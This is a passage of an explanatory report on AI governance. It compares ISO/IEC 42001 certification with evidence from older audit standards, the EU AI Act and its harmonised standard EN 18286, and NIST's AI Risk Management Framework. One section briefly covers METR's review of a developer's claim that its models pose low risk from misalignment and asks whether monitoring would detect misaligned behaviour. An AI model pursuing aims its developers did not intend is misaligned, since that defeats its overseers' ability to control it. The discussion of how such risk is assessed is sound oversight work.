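These rulings interpret medical-device law, so they do not directly apply to ISO/IEC 42001. The procedure they concern is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 certification, because TÜV Rheinland had to examine the product's design as well as the quality system. If that procedure could miss a fraud of this size, a voluntary audit of an AI management system could too.

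Suppose the X-ray company tests a large model and then supplies hospitals with a smaller one that is cheaper to run and misses more fractures. It shows the auditors genuine test reports for the large model. The policies, sign-offs and statement of applicability are all in order.

An auditor could discover this by comparing records the company keeps for different purposes. The model in the test report and the one in the hospitals would have different hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. The company's computing bills might also be far too low for the large model. Neither check involves testing the software, just as nobody needed to cut open an implant to see that PIP had stopped buying the approved gel.

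The rules on visits are no better than they were for PIP. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body must agree audit dates with the client in advance. It can make short-notice or unannounced visits to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up on a suspended client, but it does not have to make them routinely. EU law on medical devices is now stricter. Regulation (EU) 2017/745 requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test a sample of products during them. Neither ISO/IEC 17021-1 nor ISO/IEC 42006 has an equivalent requirement.

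Outright fraud is probably rare, and a standard that required auditors to treat every client as a suspect would be expensive for everyone. The French findings about the auditors are more worrying, because auditors who visit the same paying customer year after year can gradually become lenient even when the client is honest.

### Evidence from older standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good evidence about its effects, and no outcome study comparing certified organisations with similar uncertified ones appears to exist. Such a study would also be difficult because so few organisations are certified. If 5% of uncertified organisations had a serious AI incident each year and certification reduced this to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Estimates for 2026 put the number of certified organisations at only 350 to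 400.

Older standards have a longer record. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that had adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with matched companies that had not, using a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

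Matching cannot rule out that well-run companies are more likely both to adopt a standard and to prosper. Even if ISO 9001 caused the improvements, they mainly benefited the companies and their staff. The weak result on injuries is not very surprising, since ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, but it is a reason not to assume that better management will reduce harm. For AI, the study suggests that certification is compatible with commercial success, but it provides little evidence on whether certification prevents harms such as wrongly rejected job applicants or missed fractures.

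Evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is more relevant because that standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, lets each organisation set its own objectives and contains no limit on the harm it may do. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed more than 3,000 US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after controlling for each facility's past emissions and compliance, and attempting to correct for facilities' choice of whether to join.

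This suggests that a standard without a pass mark can still reduce harm to outsiders. But the facilities also had to obey air pollution law, and inspectors could penalise them for violations. ISO 14001 may have worked well because managers had a measurable quantity to reduce and a regulator to worry about. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants may have no such quantity or regulator.

The best evidence on auditors themselves comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and under the normal system each plant chose and paid its own. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59%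 did.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a system in which each plant received a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution.

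The researchers introduced these changes together, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. It does show that auditors' reports can depend heavily on who selects and pays the auditors. Clients seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification select and pay their own auditors, and the ban on consulting, which removes a different conflict of interest, does not change that.

The 80% figure should not be applied to AI audits. The Gujarat auditors measured a physical quantity against a legal limit, so a second team could show that a report was false. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor makes judgements on which two honest people might differ, such as whether a company had good reason to exclude a control. Accreditation bodies also supervise certification bodies, which may discourage the worst behaviour. Still, they could adopt the trial's method of sending a second team to repeat randomly selected audits. Large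 differences between the two teams' findings would be a warning sign even if neither team was clearly right.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer can also judge a company's safety claim directly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the risk reporting of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the arguments for it.

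Anthropic also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited certification body, had certified its AI management system. A customer would need the scope statement on the current certificate to find out which models and activities the certification covers.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the management system meet the standard? | Is the risk as low as the company claims? |
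| Basis for judgement | The standard and the client's own criteria | METR's assessment of the evidence |
| What outsiders see | A certificate and its scope | The reasons for the conclusion, including doubts |

The certificate and the review are consistent, because a company can assess risks on schedule, obtain every approval and file every record, and still produce an assessment that fails to justify its conclusion. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could object if the company had set an objective of detecting misaligned behaviour and its monitoring clearly did not achieve this. But the auditor would need to understand the subject about as well as METR's reviewers to notice the problem, and one year of AI-related experience is unlikely to be enough.

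A review like METR's is much more useful than a certificate for finding out whether a model is dangerous, because the reviewers can give reasons, disagree with the company and reach a conclusion more complicated than a pass. But such reviews also have drawbacks that certification was designed to avoid. No accreditation body checks the reviewers, and another team might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. A review of a safety claim also covers only what bears on that claim, while certification auditors must examine the whole management system, including suppliers, complaints and staff training.

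Most AI systems do not need a review this deep. A shop that uses a bought-in chatbot does not need specialists to examine it for catastrophic risk. But the X-ray company could pay for a smaller review, in which two outside radiologists and a statistician read its test report and state publicly whether the evidence supports the claimed detection rate. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require this, and a certification body could not provide it as advice to its own client.

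## Comparison with the EU AI Act and its quality-management standard

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, but the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding on anyone who sells or uses certain AI systems in the European Union. The Act treats an AI system as a product. It bans a few practices and places its strictest product duties on high-risk systems, which must meet a set of requirements before they reach the market.

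Most of these duties fall on the provider, which places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and others fall on the deployer, which uses the system. The retail chain that built a tool to rank job applicants is both, because building a system and using it in-house counts as putting it into service.

### Which systems are high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, if those laws require an outside assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. A provider can argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people.

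The X-ray company's fracture detector is high-risk by the first route because it is a medical device. The ranking tool is high-risk by the second, and the chain can't use the exception because predicting how suitable someone is for a job is profiling. The energy supplier's chatbot is probably not high-risk, so the supplier mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

### The postponed dates

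The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

- Annex III uses, such as recruitment: 2 December 2027.
- AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices: 2 August 2028.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the official text, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment's second recital lists late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies among the reasons for the changes. A timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

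If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, they generally apply to it only after a significant change in its design (Article 111). The chain could therefore start using its tool in 2027 and stay outside most of the high-risk rules for some time, as long as it did not significantly change the design.

The amendment changed many other articles. Their current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke with additions in green and deletions in red.

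### Testing, accuracy and the quality management system

Four articles contain most of what a provider has to do before release.

**Article 9** requires a risk management system for each high-risk AI system. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluates them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the intended purpose.

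"Prior defined" means that the provider sets the threshold before testing. The Act does not define "probabilistic", but the natural reading is a limit on a rate or probability, such as the stroke company's rule that its software may miss no more than 2% of strokes. The Act contains no such figure and doesn't mention sample sizes or confidence levels, so a provider could set a 2% limit and then test too few cases to show that the system meets it.

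The provider therefore chooses the pass mark under the Act, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001, but under the Act a national authority can overrule that choice. If the retail chain set its fairness limit at 65% instead of 90%, the authority could conclude that this was not appropriate for a recruitment tool and order the chain to correct it.

**Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so a hospital could read the fracture detector's performance in the manual. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company decides whether users need that information. If a system keeps learning after release, Article 15 also requires its provider to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs become input for later learning. This would happen if the X-ray software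 learned from reports by radiologists who had relied on it.

Article 17 requires a quality management system and is the part of the Act most like ISO/IEC 42001. It lists 13 elements, including a compliance strategy, data management, incident reporting, and procedures for testing before, during and after development, including how often to test.

The fourth is **Article 43**, on conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements.

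The provider also has to write technical documentation, and Annex IV includes all test reports in it, dated and signed. Providers keep this documentation for ten years. That makes it harder to repeat a test until the system passes and then show only the last report, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not prevent. (The 2026 amendment simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for some slightly larger ones.)

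Some tests require data that privacy law normally protects. To find out whether the ranking tool disadvantages disabled applicants, the chain has to know which applicants are disabled. Unlike a voluntary standard, the Act can permit the use of such data. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process it to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only where strictly necessary. The recitals of the 2026 amendment extend this permission to deployers and to other AI systems.

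### Who carries out the assessment

Providers can assess many high-risk systems themselves. Others need a notified body, as PIP's breast implants did.

| System | Category | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants | Annex III, employment | The provider |
| Software that infers shoppers' emotions from their faces | Annex III, biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
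| Fracture detector | Annex I, medical device | A notified body, under medical-device law |
| Customer-service chatbot | Usually not high-risk | Nobody |

The first row applies to every category in Annex III except biometrics. For these, the provider follows a procedure called internal control (Annex VI):

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements.
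3. It checks that the design process and the plans for monitoring match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database, without having to show the evidence to an outsider first.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can therefore involve more independent scrutiny before release than the Act requires. If the retail chain is certified, an auditor from another company may have read its test reports, while under the Act the chain alone decides that its tool is good enough. The Act relies mostly on checks after release, when an authority can ask for the documentation and act on what it finds. That works only if the authorities have enough capable staff, and the delays described in the 2026 amendment are a reason to doubt that they do.

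A notified body that assesses an AI system under the Act's own procedure (Annex VII) has powers that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor lacks. It can obtain the training and test data, and if it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.

### The duties side by side

The middle column gives the verb ISO/IEC 42001 uses. The right-hand column lists legal duties and the size of the fine.

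| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Define and document verification and validation measures, if the organisation includes A.6.2.4 (shall); evaluate the system against its criteria (should) | Test before placing on the market or putting into service (9) |
| Thresholds | Set evaluation criteria, with acceptable error rates as one example (should) | Define metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing (9); declare accuracy in the instructions (15) |
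| Impact on people | Assess the impact of AI systems on individuals, groups and societies (shall) | Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (9); some deployers also assess fundamental rights (27) |
| Failure to meet criteria | Reconsider or manage the deficiencies (should); review risk treatments that prove ineffective (shall) | Do not release a system that fails the Act's requirements (16); correct, withdraw, disable or recall one already released (20) |
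| Reassessment | Repeat risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are coming (shall) | Review risks throughout the life cycle (9); monitor after release (72); repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification (43) |
| Penalties | The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (99) |

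Under the Act, the provider must ensure that the system meets the requirements, and a failed test is evidence that it doesn't. However, the Act does not explicitly forbid the release of a system that misses its own threshold.

The stroke company could still narrow its intended use to the three groups of callers that passed, because the threshold has to be appropriate to the intended purpose. Raising the threshold from 2% to 5% for the fourth group would be riskier. The company would need to set the new threshold before a new test and explain why 5% was appropriate for these callers when it had thought 2% was right for everyone.

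The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies, so one with a turnover of €4 million could face at most €120,000. Breaking one of the Act's outright bans can bring a larger fine.

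### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess an Annex III system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. AI for critical infrastructure is exempt.

The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect, what could harm them, how staff will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong. The deployer must then notify the authority of the results.

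A private shop chain is not on that list, so Article 27 would not apply if it used the ranking tool only to hire its own staff. A city council using the same tool would have to do the assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 is broader, because every certified organisation has to assess the impact of the AI systems it covers, but weaker, because the organisation decides who sees the result.

The Act gives applicants some protection that the standard does not. Under Article 26, the chain must tell them that it uses a high-risk AI system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, so a rejected applicant could ask what part the software's ranking had played.

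### Monitoring and substantial modification

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as the system is in use, and to check whether it still meets the requirements. The X-ray company's monthly alarm for missed fractures would be a sensible part of this, but the company needs an arrangement with hospitals to get the data. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine what needs monitoring but doesn't expressly require it to monitor each product's accuracy.

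Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such deadlines.

A "substantial modification" triggers a new conformity assessment. This is a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

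- The chain retrains the model every three months. It planned this from the start, and its documentation describes the data, the test and the 90% limit. This is not a substantial modification.
- A developer adds data from applicants' social media accounts, which nobody had planned, and the shortlisting rate for people with career breaks falls to 80% of the rate for others. This probably is one, because the change may mean that the tool no longer meets the requirements.
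- The chain starts using the tool to decide on promotions. The intended purpose has changed, so it needs a new assessment even if the promotion decisions turn out to be fair.

A "significant change" under ISO/IEC 42001 is a different test from the Act's "substantial modification", and the organisation defines it. If a factory closed and the chain suddenly received applications from hundreds of engineers, that could well be a significant change to the risks, but it would not be a substantial modification because the system would be the same. The provider would have to identify the change through its continuing risk management under Article 9.

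The line can be hard to draw in practice. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, works through several cases, including changes to a system that evaluates job candidates and the addition of agentic capabilities to a general-purpose system.

The question also matters to customers, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties (Article 25). A hospital that retrained the fracture detector on its own patients' data, in a way the company had not planned for, could become responsible for the documentation, the monitoring and the conformity assessment.

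### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish compliance

ISO/IEC 42001 starts from risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act starts from protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights, one product at a time. This usual explanation of the difference is slightly incomplete, because the standard also requires organisations to consider consequences for individuals and societies. However, it does not specify how highly organisations must rank those consequences. An organisation can record a harm to applicants, judge it acceptable under its own criteria and still conform.

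The EU AI Act requires a provider to show that each high-risk system complies. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system whose scope may exclude the product and whose list of controls may exclude testing.

BSI (2026), the British standards body, which also sells certification, compared the requirements of Article 17 with existing standards. It found that neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides a compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment. It also found that ISO/IEC 42001 has only process-level requirements for the design, verification and validation of each AI system, and that the organisation can choose which of the related controls to apply. The organisation can also choose among the data controls in Annex A.

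The certificate can still help a provider, because the records behind it (test reports, data inventories, impact assessments) are much the same as those the Act's technical documentation requires. A company with good records has less to write, but it still has to check each one against the legal requirement.

### EN 18286:2026

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 to fill this gap. Their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as the first standard in support of the Act and a clearer route to showing conformity, especially with Article 17. The details below come from the October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286*, so clause numbers and wording may differ in the published edition.

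The draft EN 18286 defines quality as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". ISO 9001 also includes customer expectations. Under the draft's definition, a ranking tool that recruiters find slow and unattractive can still fully meet the standard for quality if it complies with the law.

The draft also narrows the definition of "requirement" to needs that are "stated and obligatory", leaving out the generally implied needs that ISO/IEC 42001 includes.

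The draft defines validation differently again, as verification where the specified requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. A system therefore needs adequate requirements and has to meet them. The X-ray software that missed its five-second requirement but did well in a hospital trial could not count as validated under the draft while that requirement remained in place.

**Verification and validation (8.4).** Both parts of this clause use "shall", and a provider cannot drop them by writing a justification, as it could with control A.6.2.4. The provider must:

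- test each AI system against its specifications;
- write test plans that suit the intended purpose and the foreseeable misuse it has identified;
- include numerical limits, ranges or other suitable measures for accepting the results;
- make the tests reproducible;
- validate the system during and after development, and finish validating it before release;
- keep written evidence of the results and conclusions.

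This closes a loophole in A.6.2.4, whose literal wording lets a company write a test plan and never run a test. The requirement to finish validation before release also covers modifications that are not substantial, so the chain would have to validate each quarterly update of its tool.

Like the Act, the draft contains no figures. The phrase "other suitable measures" also allows a provider to avoid numbers, although the Act's reference to probabilistic thresholds limits this.

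The draft only recommends that providers consider consulting interested parties on fundamental rights. One of its examples, which are not binding, describes it as "essential" to consult workers and their representatives about systems for recruiting or managing workers.

**Changes (9.3).** The provider must have a process to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones, where either could amount to a substantial modification. It must also keep reviewing the system to ensure that the risks are still acceptable. Under this clause, the documentation for "pre-determined changes", such as the chain's quarterly retraining, can include what will change, how performance should change, the data and test methods, the numerical limits for accepting each update, and the cumulative effect of all the planned changes. Estimating the cumulative effect in advance is useful because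 it might help the provider notice when small losses add up.

### Correspondence with ISO/IEC 42001

Annex D of the draft matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

| Draft EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| 4.1 to 4.3 General, regulatory requirements, scope | 4.4, 4.2 and 4.3 |
| 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance | No match |
| 4.5 Documented information | 7.5 |
| 5 Management responsibility | 5 |
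| 6 Planning | 6 |
| 7 Support | 7 |
| 8 Product realization, including verification and validation | 8 |
| 9 Operation and control, including changes, monitoring and incidents | No match |
| 10 Performance evaluation | 9 |
| 10.3 Improvement | 10 |

A certified company could use this table to see where it has work to do, but should not rely on it too heavily. The table matches clause 8 of the draft with clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001 but leaves out Annex A, which contains the ISO/IEC 42001 controls on testing. The match therefore does not show that a certified company has covered testing.

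The blank next to clause 9, by contrast, understates the overlap with ISO/IEC 42001. According to a note in the draft, the clause's rules on documenting nonconformities (9.6.2) are identical to part of clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001. Several other passages, including those on top management and the quality policy, are modified versions of ISO/IEC 42001 text. The draft expressly does not require a separate management system, so a company that already has one can extend it.

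### Citation in the Official Journal

EN 18286 is a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Such a standard gains legal force when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise.

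The Commission has cited EN 18286:2026 in the Official Journal. The reference was published on 14 October 2026 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced it five days later.

Pages that give a different status for the standard are older. A June record in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *EN 18286* (2026) lists it as "Not Harmonized", and BSI's slides from July describe it as neither published nor cited. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), CEN-CENELEC expected the citation later in the year.

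The presumption of conformity lasts only while the standard's reference stays on the Commission's list. The Commission can also cite a standard with restrictions, so a provider should read the citing decision as well as the standard.

### Annex ZA and the gap in Article 40

Annex ZA of a harmonised standard lists which parts of the law its clauses cover. In the draft of EN 18286, the list contains:

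- the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires technical documentation before release;
- all 13 elements of Article 17(1), although the element on risk management is covered only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9;
- Article 72, on monitoring after release.

Article 17(2), on adapting the quality management system to the size of the provider, is marked "Not covered". Articles 9 and 15 are missing, so even a provider that follows EN 18286 fully gets no presumption that its testing thresholds are appropriate or that its system is accurate enough.

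The presumption may also not extend to Article 17. Under Article 40(1) as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems that follow a cited standard are presumed to conform with the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which contains Articles 8 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, and Article 72 is in another chapter. On a strict reading, only one sentence in the list, about technical documentation, qualifies.

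Other texts support the strict reading. In a recital to its standardisation request, the European Commission says the presumption covers the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The draft of EN 18286 also places the Act's "essential requirements" in Section 2, although its Annex ZA treats Article 17 as if it were one of them.

The strict reading is stronger on the 2024 wording, because neither an annex to a standard nor the Commission's decision to cite the standard can widen a regulation. The argument for a broader reading is that CEN and CENELEC wrote the standard specifically for Article 17, at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cited it, so a presumption about a single sentence would be an odd result. Parliament and the Council can change Article 40(1), so a provider should check the amended text before relying on either reading.

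A formal presumption of conformity matters less in practice than in law. Even without one, an authority would struggle to fault the quality management system of a provider that had followed a standard the Commission had requested and cited, because it would have to explain what was wrong with following that standard. It would have an easier case if the provider had followed only ISO/IEC 42001.

### The companion standards

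The standards that come closest to the difficult questions about testing are still missing. The table gives the latest dated status for each.

| Subject | Draft | Article | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Draft, 2026 |
| Quality and governance of data | prEN 18284 | 10 | Not yet published, October 2025 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | Not yet published, October 2025 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Draft, July 2026 |
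| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | Not yet published, October 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Draft, July 2026 |

The Commission had cited none of these other standards when it cited EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act, in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228* (2026), on risk management, carries the usual warning that a draft can change without notice. The draft on logging has already changed. Its planned title in 2025 also covered transparency and human oversight, but the title in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) mentions only logging. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) contains the draft on cybersecurity.

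Clause 8.4 of the draft EN 18286 requires limits for accepting test results and refers to prEN 18229-2 for more on testing accuracy. Following prEN 18229-2 will not give a provider a presumption of conformity until CEN and CENELEC finish it and the Commission cites it. Until then, the X-ray company has to choose its own method and justify it with evidence.

The company that reads shoppers' emotions can assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, to the requirements in Section 2. EN 18286 covers almost none of those requirements. If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027 and the Commission has not adopted common specifications, the company will need a notified body to assess the system.

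Who writes these documents therefore matters a good deal. Job applicants and patients have a stake in it, since a standard on accuracy could influence how many errors an authority will tolerate. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards bodies develop them.

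## Comparison with NIST's framework and older quality standards

In the United States, the closest counterpart to ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It covers many of the same subjects, but nobody issues certificates for following it. Two older ISO standards, one for quality management and one for medical devices, have firmer rules on release than either document.

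### How NIST's framework works

The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. Under Map, the organisation works out what a system is for and whom it could affect. Under Measure, it tests the system and assesses the risks, and under Manage it decides what to do about them. NIST divides the functions into 72 outcomes for the organisation to achieve, each with a short description and a number such as Measure 2.5.

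NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) allows an organisation to choose among the outcomes and to work through the functions in almost any order. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation leave out controls, but it requires a written justification, which NIST does not require.

The organisation again sets its own pass mark. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the level of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. Under the framework, organisations should follow any limits set by laws or industry rules and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where there are none. NIST concedes that the framework may not yet be usable where people can't decide how much risk to tolerate.

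### Outcomes on validity, reliability and safety

Measure 2.5 and Measure 2.6 come closest to verification and validation.

Under Measure 2.5, the organisation demonstrates that the system it is about to deploy is valid and reliable, and documents how far its results apply beyond the conditions of development. NIST takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000:2015, so the word means the same as it does in control A.6.2.4. The X-ray company could meet Measure 2.5 with a successful trial on adults' wrists and a clear warning that it has not tested the system on children's wrists.

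Under Measure 2.6, the organisation regularly evaluates the system for safety. The organisation also shows that the remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely, particularly outside the conditions it can handle. For example, if a nurse gives the wrist software an X-ray of an ankle, the software fails safely if it reports "cannot assess" instead of a dangerous "no fracture". The guidance in B.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 mentions safety requirements but does not expressly cover failing safely.

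Four other outcomes affect how an organisation tests:

- Measure 1.1: it starts with the most significant risks, and records any that it will not or cannot measure.
- Measure 1.3: people who did not build the system take part in regular assessments.
- Measure 2.3: it demonstrates performance in conditions similar to those of deployment.
- Measure 2.13: it evaluates whether its own metrics and testing processes work.

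Measure 1.1 would be useful to the retail chain, which could not turn "fewer people from this town apply for jobs" into a test, because the chain would at least have to record that it was not measuring this effect.

NIST also recommends that organisations report measures of uncertainty with their test results, such as the upper bound the stroke company calculated for its miss rate. ISO/IEC 42001 does not recommend this.

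### The decision to proceed

Manage 1.1 is the framework's release decision, in which the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purposes and objectives and whether development or deployment should go ahead.

NIST expects two decisions on whether to proceed. The first is an initial "go/no-go decision" after the Map function, before any testing. The retail chain could have used it to stop its project when staff found that managers had interviewed applicants with career breaks half as often as others. If the chain had gone ahead anyway, Manage 1.1 would have required a second decision after the first version of the tool failed its fairness test.

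Manage 1.1 does not specify who decides, what evidence they need or what should follow if the answer is no, but Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. The framework also recommends that development and deployment stop safely when a system's risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, until the organisation can manage them. This is more direct than the advice on release in ISO/IEC 42001, but the framework is voluntary and the organisation largely decides which risks are unacceptable.

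### Revisions and drafts on testing

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment under a new name, the SI Risk Management Framework. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the heading that NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page updated in September 2026, now uses for the agency's work on AI. The illustration with the announcement shows the same four functions, but under NIST's numbering rules a new first number means a major revision, so some outcomes will probably change. Organisations can keep using version 1.0 until NIST finishes the new one.

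Some of the changes to the framework come from the White House. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a note NIST added to its *Executive Summary* (2023). Map 1.2, which mentions demographic diversity, and Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, are likely to be affected. The outcomes on validity, safety and the decision to proceed mention none of these subjects.

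Since its 2025 outline for a testing standard, NIST has continued to work on guidance and evaluation:

- In April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, it released a concept note for a version of the framework adapted to critical infrastructure.
- In July 2026 it launched a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that it will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If those data stay private, models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.
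- In November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extent to which AI improves what a person can do, such as how much further an amateur hacker gets with a model's help.

This work could make evaluations better and easier to compare, but an organisation that uses the framework still decides which of these methods to adopt. The framework's online playbook, which includes a chapter called *Measure*, has suggestions for each outcome. NIST plans to update the playbook after it updates the framework.

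### What the crosswalk matches

NIST has a crosswalk, a table that matches all 72 outcomes in its framework to provisions in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Twelve of the outcomes match B.6.2.4, the guidance on verification and validation. The table below gives the matches for the outcomes most relevant to testing and release.

| NIST outcome | Subject | Matches in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
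| Measure 2.1 | Records of test sets, metrics and tools | B.4.2, B.6.2.4, B.6.2.7, B.8.4 |
| Measure 2.3 | Performance in conditions similar to deployment | B.6.2.6, B.7.4 |
| Measure 2.5 | Validity and reliability | B.6.2.4, B.6.2.5, B.6.2.7, B.8.2 |
| Measure 2.6 | Safety | 8.2, B.6.2.4, B.6.2.6, B.6.2.8 |
| Measure 2.11 | Fairness and bias | B.5.4, B.5.5 |
| Measure 2.13 | Effectiveness of the testing itself | B.6.2.4, B.6.2.6 |
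| Manage 1.1 | Decision to proceed | B.6.1.3, B.6.2.4, B.9.2, B.9.3, B.9.4 |

The crosswalk matches NIST's outcomes almost entirely to the guidance in Annex B, which is worded with "should". It does not list the Annex A controls that contain the requirements. A company could therefore have a match for Measure 2.5 in every column of its spreadsheet without identifying anything that an auditor can insist on.

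Some of the matching is also doubtful. The crosswalk does not match Measure 2.3 with B.6.2.4, even though B.6.2.4 suggests using test data that represent the intended domain of use. Nor does it match Manage 1.1 with B.6.2.5, the deployment guidance, where an organisation would look for advice on release. It lists B.6.2.4 twice for Manage 1.1, so one entry may be a typing error for B.6.2.5.

The crosswalk matches fairness only to the guidance on impact assessment, so a company that used it to plan its tests might write about bias in its impact assessment but never measure it.

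Some parts of each document have no real equivalent in the other. NIST's Measure 1.1 calls for a record of the risks that an organisation cannot measure. The crosswalk matches it to clauses 6.1.1 and 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, but neither clause expressly requires such a record. NIST's framework has nothing like ISO/IEC 42001's statement of applicability. The crosswalk also omits clause 8.1, which requires an organisation to carry out the controls it has chosen, although much of the obligation to run planned tests depends on that clause.

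### Shared topics and unequal strictness

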